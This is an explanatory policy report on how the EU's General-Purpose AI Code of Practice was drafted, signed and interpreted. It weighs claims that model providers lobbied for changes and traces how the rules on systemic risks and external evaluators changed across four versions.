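| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | None | 12 commitments, 40 measures |

The European Commission announced the first draft, which drew on the 2024 questionnaire, in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The second draft added detail and preliminary examples of performance indicators, and it took more account of a provider's size. The third had two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 only for providers of models with systemic risk. It also introduced a standard form for documenting a model, which the final Code kept.

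The final text has twelve commitments in three chapters, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counted 40 measures under them. Five of these measures concern copyright, and one of the five, on respecting rightsholders' objections when crawling the web, has five points. The number of commitments fell from 18 to twelve, but one commitment can absorb the measures of another, so judging whether the Code became weaker requires comparing the measures themselves.

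### What one participant could do in a round

The first draft came out on Thursday, 14 November 2024, and the working groups met the following week. A researcher in Working Group 2 who tests models for dangerous capabilities, for example, would have had to read the draft within days, because the meeting was the only chance in that round to question the chairs directly.

The meetings took place online. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), participants could comment aloud, put questions to the chairs, and answer the chairs' questions in interactive polls. Hundreds of people were entitled to attend, so few can have spoken at length. The others could give their views in the polls, but only on questions that the chairs had chosen and worded. At the end of the week, the chairs summarized the discussions for the whole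 plenary.

The researcher could also respond in writing through an online platform, and had two weeks to do so. A written response was the best place for a technical argument, such as why a proposed evaluation would miss a capability that appears only after further training. The researcher then waited for the next draft to see whether the argument had made a difference.

The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, roughly one for every three people in the plenary. They published the second draft five weeks after the first, which left them about three weeks after the comment period to read the submissions and rewrite the text. An even split would have given each of the 13 about 27 submissions, but many must have needed more than one reader because they covered more than one group's subject.

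In the second round, written comments were due on 15 January 2025, the day Working Group 2 met. Working Group 4 met on 16 January and the copyright discussion followed on 17 January, so participants in those two meetings had to submit their comments before they heard the chairs explain the draft. The round lasted nearly four weeks, but that included Christmas and New Year.

The third round was better ordered because the survey stayed open until 30 March, after the groups had met in the week of 17 March. Anyone could read the draft, and the chairs had built a website to make it easier to follow, with explanations of some parts. Only participants could fill in the survey, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). An expert who had missed the August 2024 call could read the draft but would have needed a participant to pass on a comment.

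The number of people who commented on the third draft is less certain. In its closing message, the AI Office counted more than 1,600 responses over three rounds. Subtracting the 354 and 336 submissions from the earlier rounds leaves more than 900. If the total also includes the 427 answers to the 2024 questionnaire, the third round brought in closer to 480. The Office may also have counted comments on separate parts of the draft as separate responses. The third round was probably still the busiest, and it was most participants' last chance to comment on the text.

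While the chairs drafted the code, the AI Office was preparing its template for the public summary of training content. It showed the plenary a preliminary structure, which gave participants another opportunity to comment on the template after the 2024 questionnaire. They had until 31 January 2025 to do so, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page describing the drafting process.

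### Workshops for providers and meetings with governments

Providers could do everything the other participants could, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Office held the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. It announced two discussions, one on systemic risk and one on transparency and copyright, in which the chairs would ask questions based partly on the providers' answers to the questionnaire. Providers could therefore tell the chairs what they considered workable before the chairs had published any wording. The other participants had submitted written answers by then but had their first working group meetings only after the draft was published.

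The workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) promised high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary. A civil society group could learn from such minutes which subjects came up, and perhaps what the objections were, but not which company made them.

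Further workshops followed each draft, and the fourth set was in the week of 24 March 2025. By then, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs had also planned workshops for civil society and for downstream companies. These came late in the process, when the Code's structure was largely settled.

Governments also had access. Between the first and second drafts, the chairs met the AI Board's group on general-purpose AI on 27 November, the full Board on 10 December and a working group of the European Parliament on 11 December. The Office also invited public bodies from other countries that work on AI risks to follow the plenary as observers. A change between two drafts could have come from a ministry, a parliamentarian, a provider or one of several hundred written comments, so it is difficult to credit any one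 participant.

### From the third draft to adoption

The Office had hoped to present the final Code in April 2025, and the Act required it by 2 May. It came out on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the providers' duties began to apply. The chairs spent more than three months on the last revision, longer than on either earlier revision, and published no draft for comment during that time.

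According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while a group of members of the European Parliament complained that nobody had consulted Parliament on late changes. For participants without access to the final draft, commenting on the third draft was the last chance to influence the wording through the official procedure.

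The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties took effect. In its opinion, the Commission concluded that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission had asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, so the earliest signatories signed before knowing the decision, though few can have expected a rejection.

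### Who signed

A provider can sign at any time by sending the AI Office a form completed by a senior executive or someone else with authority to bind the company. If a company did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the Office would allow for the short notice by treating the company as acting in good faith and helping it comply. Smaller providers can sign the safety and security chapter even if none of their models poses systemic risk, as long as they specify which models they will apply it to.

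In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The others are IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. A further company, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

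Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, PPC Land reported. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories, but this is weaker evidence than a public refusal because a company may still be deciding, and the Commission warns that new signatures can take some time to appear. All three companies have the same legal duties as the signatories if they place their models on the EU market.

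### The Signatory Taskforce

Drafting ended in July 2025, but many commitments still need interpretation. Signatories discuss how to interpret them with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. Only signatories can join, and membership is optional. Most have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). The Office must call at least one meeting a year and can call more on its own initiative or when members ask.

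Taskforce members exchange views on how to apply the Code and discuss new research relevant to it. They may also comment on guidance the Office is preparing, although this does not replace public consultation. The Taskforce may gather information from third parties, so an outside researcher, though not a member, could contribute if the Office or the members decided they needed particular expertise.

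The Office publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and member list in a handbook called the Vademecum. It has also committed to registering the meetings and publishing high-level summaries that leave out commercially confidential matters, so outsiders can learn more about which topics were discussed than about the arguments members made.

These discussions come close to the substance of the Code. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office and the signatories discussed using information on how people use models to improve risk assessments after release. They also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to change its safety measures if a competitor releases a highly capable model that may be unsafe. The Office insisted that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional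 circumstances and with safeguards.

The third subject was web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Signatories are to explain publicly which crawlers they use and how these follow a site's instructions not to copy its content. Rightsholders should be able to be notified automatically when that information changes.

Safety researchers might have useful evidence on how exceptional the circumstances must be for a marginal-risk clause to apply. They could, for instance, measure how much a competitor's release adds to existing risk. The Office can settle its position on such a question without reopening the Code, and the signatories are present when it explains what it expects. Researchers who want to be heard have to send their evidence to the Office separately or persuade a signatory to raise it.

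### The code on AI-generated content

The Office has since organised a second code, under Article 50(7), on marking and labelling content that AI systems generate or manipulate. It concerns two duties. Companies that provide generative systems must mark the output in a machine-detectable form, and those that use the systems must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts. Independent chairs and vice-chairs again led the drafting, this time with two working groups, one for each duty.

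There were fewer groups because the subject was narrower, but the Office also changed the order of work. The chairs presented their first ideas to the working groups and invited written submissions before writing a first draft. At the first workshop on disclosure, participants discussed exceptions for uses that deceive nobody, how to treat content that is only partly AI-generated, and whether people would stop noticing labels if they saw too many. For the first Code, only providers had such a discussion with the chairs before the first draft appeared.

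The second process was also easier for outsiders to follow. The European Commission put the minutes of the early working group meetings online with a list of participants, so outsiders can at least see which organisations attended and what they discussed. For the code on general-purpose AI, it had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops only with the plenary, and the call had said only that it might publish participants' names.

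More kinds of organisation could sign, because the European Commission accepted firms that make tools for marking or detecting content as well as companies that provide or use generative systems. It set a deadline of 27 July 2026 for a place on the first public list of signatories. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that more than 180 organisations signed. The number of stakeholders who contributed to the drafting was also more than 180. Many more companies make or use generative systems than train large models, so the far longer list of signatories does not mean that this code was more popular with industry.

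The Omnibus made the same change to how both codes are approved. If the Commission finds the code on AI-generated content inadequate, it can still impose common rules through an implementing act.

### How the Code can change

Under Article 56(8), the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes. The first review of the Code on general-purpose AI is due by July 2027. The European Commission says the Office may also update the Code when the technology or the risks change, or when experience with the rules shows a need. The amended Article 56(6) also requires the Commission and the AI Board to monitor regularly whether the Code is achieving its objectives. Evidence that a commitment does not work in practice would be relevant to that monitoring.

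A review can lead to a new text for signatories to sign, or the Office can leave the Code as it is and issue guidance on what a term means, which requires no new signatures.

The Commission has said only that the Office may propose a "streamlined process" for reviews and updates, and has not promised to bring back the plenary. The process could be a shorter version of the 2024 procedure, with fresh drafts and a survey, or a discussion that starts in the Signatory Taskforce and includes everyone else later. In 2024, the Office gave applicants less than four weeks to join, so a researcher who wants to take part in the next revision would benefit from registering their organisation in the Transparency Register and gathering proof of expertise before the Office opens a call.

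## Who shaped the Code of Practice

People still disagree about whose wishes the Code of Practice reflects. Campaign groups argue that the largest model developers had privileged treatment and used it to weaken the text. Some of those developers call the Code too heavy, and authors' organisations reject its copyright chapter. The dispute is easier to follow with three terms kept apart:

- **Access** means being heard. A company with access gets a meeting with the drafters or an early look at the text.
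- **Influence** means changing the text. A company has influence if a clause would read differently without its intervention.
- **Capture** means changing the text against the purpose of the law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes corporate capture as a process by which regulation and public bodies come to act in corporations' interests.

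A company can have access without influence if the drafters listen but keep their wording. It can also have influence without capture, for example by showing that a proposed test would not work. Invitation lists are good evidence of access. Showing influence requires successive drafts and dated requests, and showing capture also requires an argument about what the AI Act is for.

### The charge of privileged access

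The fullest version of the charge is in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of April 2025 that the campaign group carried out with LobbyControl, a German organisation. It draws on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers. Its argument has five premises:

1. Large model providers had ways of reaching the chairs and the Commission that other participants lacked.
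2. They asked for particular changes to the Code.
3. The chairs made changes of that kind.
4. The chairs made them because the companies had asked.
5. The changes protect the public less well than the Act intended.

The evidence is strongest on access. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. About 350 other organisations had no access to these sessions. The AI Office had promised them minutes, but sources told the investigators that none arrived.

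Participants had little room to argue in the meetings open to everyone. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked, and the Office normally took the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which defends free expression, said there was no chat and that people could react to speakers only with emojis. According to the Commission, participants commented aloud. Both accounts may be accurate, because participants could apply for speaking slots. Sometimes, though, the deadline to apply passed before they had seen the document. They also had no full list of who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up later to find allies.

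In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. By headcount it was right, since providers were only about 4% of participants. The European Partnership for Democracy, which criticised the process, put civil society at 11% and industry at nearly half, so most industry participants must have been companies or associations that do not develop large models. But the plenary never voted on the wording, and without a vote, a small group that meets the drafters separately can have more influence than a large one that sends in questions.

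Consultants also worked between the participants and the chairs. The Commission had hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) to support the drafting, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells its services alongside Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and CEPS counts large technology companies among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the issue to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.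 The ties gave the consultants a possible motive to favour providers. Showing that they did so would require comparing their summaries with the original comments, and the campaigners had no such comparison.

A second accusation concerns the last months of drafting, when the chairs published nothing. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had just retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a nonprofit. Their article gives no source for the claim, but the IAPP report that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft makes it more believable. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), an academic article, repeats the concern but adds no independent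 support, because it cites only the earlier piece, which Oueslati also co-wrote.

Nemitz and Oueslati also describe how a company could influence the Code with very little access. Some people in the EU measured the Code's success by the number of large companies that signed, so a company could bargain by threatening to stay out. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission could adopt the Code without the companies' signatures. Since the Digital Omnibus, the Commission can no longer give a code general validity, so the threat may work better when the Code is next revised.

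Critics who allege capture can cite *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026), a peer-reviewed study by two political scientists. They compared the AI Act, the Code and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, coding each text for features such as the risks it names and the actors it treats as fit to govern AI. They conclude that the Code makes large technology companies co-producers of regulation and carries a risk of capture. Their method can show how large a role the Code gives companies, but not who put a clause there or whether the companies wanted it.

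### The replies

The best defence of the provider workshops is that the Act gives providers a larger role in writing codes than civil society. Gardhouse and colleagues, who criticise the Act's reliance on industry, also read it as giving providers the lead. On this reading, the Office was generous to let in so many others. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since civil society got a place that the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct contact with the chairs. The providers' larger role explains why they had separate workshops, but it does not excuse the missing minutes, and Article 56 does not mention showing a late draft to providers alone.

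Defenders can also point to the chairs' independence. In a closing statement that the Future of Life Institute has put online, the chairs of the safety and security chapter describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The AI Office had screened them for financial interests, and neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor Nemitz and Oueslati accuse any chair of having one. Their independence is a good answer to a charge of corruption, but nobody has made that charge. A drafter with no financial interest can still hear more from one side than the other and want that side to sign the code.

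Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to van der Geest, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. The extra access could therefore no longer bring them much influence. Some groups, including Reporters Without Borders, had already left the process. Others stayed because they feared that the minimum requirements would fall further without them.

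### Complaints from providers and rightsholders

Many providers thought the drafts were too demanding. An unsigned two-page paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, argues that the commitments on transparency and copyright go beyond the Act, and that much of the safety section would lock in today's methods. It objects, for instance, to requiring companies to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment, and to six-monthly reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework. It also complains that providers would have to "demonstrate proof of compliance" on copyright, the same words that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes from Google's and Microsoft's papers.

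Providers got part of what they wanted. The second draft attached performance indicators to many measures, often with numerical targets. The third draft, published by the European Commission, had none, and its chairs told participants not to expect any in the final Code. In the final safety chapter, the framework review is due at least once a year instead of every six months. A safety researcher might well agree with some of these changes, because a quota of engineering hours measures effort, not whether anyone found a dangerous capability. If the industry's comments caused that change, they had influence, but it is hard to call that influence capture.

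The US government joined in. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the Code in April 2025, Euronews (2025) reported.

Meta went furthest, refusing to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Critics disagree about how much the text influenced Meta's decision. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta had already announced its refusal in February, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory describes a threat not to sign without significant changes. If Meta had already decided in February, no wording in the final text is likely to have persuaded it to sign.

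Rightsholders made the opposite complaint. Under the second draft, providers would have had to carry out copyright "due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Under the third, they only had to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets. A ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright was also replaced with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. After the final text appeared, a broad coalition of authors', performers', publishers' and producers' organisations rejected it in a joint statement as a missed opportunity to protect their rights.

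Meta and the writers each measure the Code against their own reading of the Act, so they could both be unhappy with a very lopsided text. Their shared displeasure therefore doesn't show that the Code falls near the middle of their positions. Looking at how particular provisions changed is more useful.

### Two provisions in four versions

Companies and civil society groups fought over the list of systemic risks and the rule on external evaluators. The list determines which risks providers of the most capable models must always assess, and the rule determines when someone other than the provider has to test the model.

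| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Outside evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | "Sufficient" independent expert testing |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the market, or lacks the expertise to assess it |
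| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Required unless the model is similarly safe or safer than a suitable reference model, or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator |

### How discrimination left the list

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed six risks and asked participants which others to add. Their next version, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), listed five, but only because it merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. It also created a weaker category of "additional risks", which included privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and harm to democratic processes. Signatories had to consider these when looking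 for further systemic risks, but did not have to treat them as systemic.

Google and Microsoft wanted large-scale illegal discrimination moved to the optional list of risks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they asked for this in identical words in confidential papers to member states. Civil society groups objected to making the assessment of harms to fundamental rights optional, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission about it. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list, so providers had to assess it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The CAIDP, a digital policy centre that belonged to three of the working groups, told the AI Office that the draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

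The next draft contained the narrow change the companies had asked for, which is fairly good evidence that they influenced it. But the Act's definition of systemic risk could also explain the change. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination arguably is not. Gardhouse and colleagues cite studies in which older, weaker language models linked Muslims with violence, and others in which language models ranked CVs differently by sex and race. They attribute the omission of discrimination to the Act's definition rather than to lobbying. A chair who reread the definition in January 2025 could have dropped discrimination without seeing either company's paper.

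However, the definition had been the same in November and December, when the chairs kept discrimination on the list. By March, there had been another round of comments, workshops and meetings with governments, so someone outside the group of chairs probably persuaded them. It may not have been Google or Microsoft. Someone else could have made the same legal point in a written submission on the second draft, as could a ministry that had read the companies' papers.

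Whether this was capture depends on how one reads the law. The Act names harm to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, which supports the critics. It also has separate rules for AI systems that sort job applicants or score borrowers, so taking discrimination off this list does not leave it unregulated. Gardhouse and colleagues answer that the companies building those systems depend on the model provider for information, and that regulators may miss a bias at the stage where a fix would work best. Both readings are reasonable, so the case for capture is weaker than the case for influence.

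The last round did not bring discrimination back. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), kept the four risks and set out a process that signatories must follow to look for others. Its examples for that process include risks to non-discrimination. Providers therefore have to consider discrimination, but they make the first judgement about whether the risk is systemic. Van der Geest had raised this objection to the third draft, asking who would decide what was foreseeable.

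### How external evaluation became the rule

The first draft of the rule on external evaluators asked for enough independent expert testing before release, by the AI Office or suitable third parties, but left open when such testing would be unnecessary or even counterproductive. In the comments, some participants called for stricter requirements and others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary.

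The chairs described these positions in the second draft. Providers said there were still too few capable evaluators, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could become a system of prior approval. Others insisted on mandatory testing before release. The chairs largely sided with the providers. They required outside assessment only in the two situations shown in the table, and let a company rely on its own staff if it had searched in good faith for an outside assessor and found none. Companies could also reject an assessor's recommendations if they recorded the disagreement in their report to the AI Office.

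This left a large gap, because a company could avoid outside testing by producing its own evidence that a new model was no riskier than existing ones, the claim an outsider would want to test. In March 2025 the think tank interface (2025) called for stringent third-party assessments and described mandatory testing before release as "fiercely contested".

The third draft required outside assessment unless a model met the conditions for an exemption, reversing the earlier default. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the draft's safeguards were much weaker overall than the first draft's, but welcomed this change because it made it harder for providers to exclude themselves. In the same revision, the chairs took discrimination off the mandatory list. Providers probably did not control that revision, since it tightened a rule that some of them wanted to be voluntary.

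The companies may have cared less about external evaluation. One nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had pushed back on it, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The text also moved most clearly towards the companies on copyright, which fits the idea that lobbying works where companies put the most effort into it, but two or three provisions are too few to establish a pattern.

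The final text kept external evaluation as the default. Samwald and colleagues exempt a company if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or if the company cannot appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The second exemption becomes harder to use as more organisations qualify as evaluators. Experts have since discussed at workshops how to judge who qualifies.

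One change made in the last, unpublished round of drafting favoured providers. The third draft required outside risk assessments "including model evaluations", while the final rule requires only outside model evaluations. Under the earlier wording, an outside assessor might also have reviewed the company's reasoning about whether its safeguards were adequate, which a company can now do internally. The change is consistent with both the claim that providers had privileged access to late drafts and the chairs' stated wish to simplify the Code.

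Testing after release caused less dispute at first. Few participants objected to it in the first draft, so the chairs made it more detailed and added a "safe harbour" to protect researchers who test models in good faith. One indicator in the second draft would have given assessors access within 30 days of a formal request. The unsigned provider paper then criticised the idea of "non-restrictive" access and proposed bug bounties and responsible disclosure instead. The indicator was removed along with all the others, but the protection for researchers remained. Under the final text, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. Providers can still choose among applicants, using criteria they publish. The final text therefore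 guarantees access instead of relying on the voluntary programmes that the provider paper proposed, but access is less open than in the second draft.

### What outsiders can check about lobbying

Brussels has three main public sources for establishing who caused a change. The Transparency Register, which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission run together, lists organisations that try to influence EU policy, the files they work on, how many people they employ for it and roughly what they spend each year. It can show that a company lobbied on the AI Act, but not what the company spent on the Code, because it does not break down spending by file. It also does not include the papers that companies hand over. Organisations supply the figures themselves. Foreign governments do not register, so there is no entry for the US mission that wrote against the Code.

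The German parliament's register is more useful for this purpose than the EU register because it requires organisations to upload their important position papers. It contains the provider paper on the second draft, which a researcher who looks only at the EU register would miss.

The Commission must also publish details of its meetings with lobbyists. Until January 2025, this duty covered only commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of departments. It now covers all managers, who must also publish minutes, but the change came too late for the first two drafts of the Code. Officials below management level are still not covered. The chairs were not Commission staff, so their conversations with companies would not normally appear in these records. Nor would a company's meeting with a national ministry, even if the ministry later raised the same point in Brussels.

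Access-to-documents requests can reveal more. Under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident, and any organisation with a registered office in the EU, can ask for documents held by the Commission, including letters and comments from companies. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this once by another 15. It may withhold documents to protect commercial interests or its own decision-making, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them. An applicant who is refused can ask for a review, and then complain to the Ombudsman or go to court. The process can be slow, as it was for Robert Gorwa's request for the 2024 questionnaire responses.

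The law covers only documents that the Commission holds. If a company sent a note directly to a chair who never passed it on, the Commission may have nothing to release. Requests to national governments can fill some of the gaps, because companies lobbied them too. Google and Microsoft sent their papers on discrimination to member states, and BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, sent a paper on the copyright chapter to a Swedish ministry.

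A narrow request for documents is most likely to succeed. For the discrimination clause, it would cover every comment on that risk that the Commission received between 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and any working versions of the mandatory list of risks from the same weeks. If discrimination was on the list when the companies' comments arrived and was removed shortly afterwards, the case that they influenced the decision would be much stronger. If it was removed before the comments arrived, the chairs must have had another reason.

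## Expert workshops and technical standards

The AI Office has been inviting evaluation experts to workshops since 2024, and the latest ones deal with who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator under the Code of Practice. The Code requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test a signatory's most capable models unless an exemption applies. The chairs settled that wording in July 2025, but it leaves many practical cases open. Someone who worked for the provider last year may or may not count as independent, and a group that is good at testing models for cyberattack skills may know little about biology. The AI Office has to decide such cases when it checks whether signatories keep their commitments.

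### What the Code leaves open

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, defines some of these words. An evaluator is "independent external" if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates, and the signatory does not control the evaluator's conclusions. To be adequately qualified, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. If it needs access to confidential information, it must also have agreed to protect it.

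The chapter gives examples of suitable credentials for people who run evaluations, whether inside or outside the company: a doctorate or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, three years of work in a relevant field, or having developed a published evaluation method that other researchers have reviewed or widely use. These are only indications.

Other terms are even vaguer. Evaluators must get "adequate" model access, information, computing power and time, but only time has a figure attached, with at least 20 business days being appropriate for most risks and methods. Evaluators can also get access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to internal data such as activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer), but only "as appropriate".

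Two passages let the meaning of such terms develop without a change to the Code's text. Signatories accept that the chapter must be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. They also recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If specialists start using a better method, signatories may have to adopt it too, without signing the Code again.

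A small group of experts can therefore have more effect here than almost anywhere else in the Office's work. The chairs of the Code had to read several hundred comments in each round, while only 19 organisations attended the Office's workshop on external evaluators in July 2026. Officials can adopt a good suggestion from a workshop by themselves, and they can drop it just as easily. The European Commission's page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of the July workshop as the Office's current views and warns that these may change as the field develops.

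The Commission also publishes studies that interpret the Code. For example, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk and turns it into a checklist.

### The workshops of 2024 and 2025

The Office held its first workshop for evaluators on 13 December 2024, while the chairs were writing the second draft of the Code. The European Commission's *Call for evaluators* (2024) was open to registered organisations and university research groups with experience in evaluating general-purpose models. According to the copy on the forum LessWrong, applicants sent abstracts of papers they had already published, and those selected were to present their methods. Applications closed on 8 December and invitations were due on 11 December, so a team abroad would have had two days to prepare.

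More than 70 organisations took part in the workshop, according to the European Commission. The workshop led to the Network of Evaluators, which brings together research institutions, companies and public bodies. Participants became members by consenting at this workshop or at the next one, in Brussels on 28 April 2025.

At the second workshop, evaluators reviewed one another's work. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that the Commission had told EU lawmakers the reviews would inform an implementing act. That act was probably the enforcement regulation the Commission adopted in July 2026. The European Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026) lists the regulation's subjects as access to models, the choice of experts and the conduct of proceedings. These leave little room for advice on what makes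 a good test, so any effect of the peer reviews is hard to find.

Eleven researchers from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a paper on how much evaluation a given risk calls for, published in *Science* in 2026. The European Commission says it builds on collaboration that followed the April workshop. The paper does not bind providers, but several of the officials who wrote it may also have to judge whether a provider's evaluations are good enough.

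### Scoring the evaluators

The Commission told lawmakers in spring 2025 that it planned no more workshops. A year later, the Code was in force and the Office's enforcement powers were about to begin. The Office organised another workshop because it needed to know which evaluators to trust.

The procedure has become fairly regular. The Office publishes a call, and experts apply in writing. Officials select participants based on these applications, and only those selected can join the closed online meeting, where officials present a text or proposal for discussion. The Office publishes a report afterwards.

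The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop of 15 July 2026 appeared on 12 June and closed on 21 June. The Office promised invitations by 7 July. Individuals and organisations could qualify through experience in running high-quality evaluations, such as red teaming (adversarial testing), studies of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task, or tests of its internal workings. They could also qualify through a record of leading work on the governance of such evaluations, such as prominent white papers.

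Members of the Network of Evaluators who could show a focus on the topic only had to mention their membership. This gave organisations that had attended in 2024 or 2025 an advantage over newcomers, who had nine days to notice the call and gather their evidence.

The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them took part. The Office presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It wants evaluators to have expertise in the risk they assess and the skills to test for it, and to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

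The participants received the proposal well but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying parts of the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied at the meeting and again in the report it published on 21 October. That report is worth reading for any organisation that wants to test models under the Code, before it approaches a provider, because it contains the Office's answers to people in the same position. Comparing the 15 July proposal with the October report would also show how far the 19 organisations changed the Office's position.

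The scoring system applies only to evaluators that providers engage. The Office decided that the workshop would not cover the requirements for Scientific Panel members or for independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. The enforcement regulation has separate rules for those appointed experts.

A score suits this problem because qualifications and independence both come in degrees. Suppose a provider has two candidates. One has tested many models for biological risks but earns half its income from the provider. The other is a university group that takes no money from companies but has never run such a test. The Code seems to rule out both. A scoring system could measure how far each falls short, but the Office would still have to decide whether a high score for qualifications can make up for a low score for independence. Separate minimums for qualifications and independence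 would be closer to the Code's wording, which requires both.

The strictness of the Office's criteria for outside evaluators also affects how often outside testing happens. A signatory that uses the exemption for failing to find a qualified evaluator can still release its model without an outside test, though it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. Stricter criteria make each evaluation more credible, but fewer organisations can meet them, so more signatories could use the exemption. There may already be few such organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of model providers, describes the supply of third-party assessors as relatively nascent.

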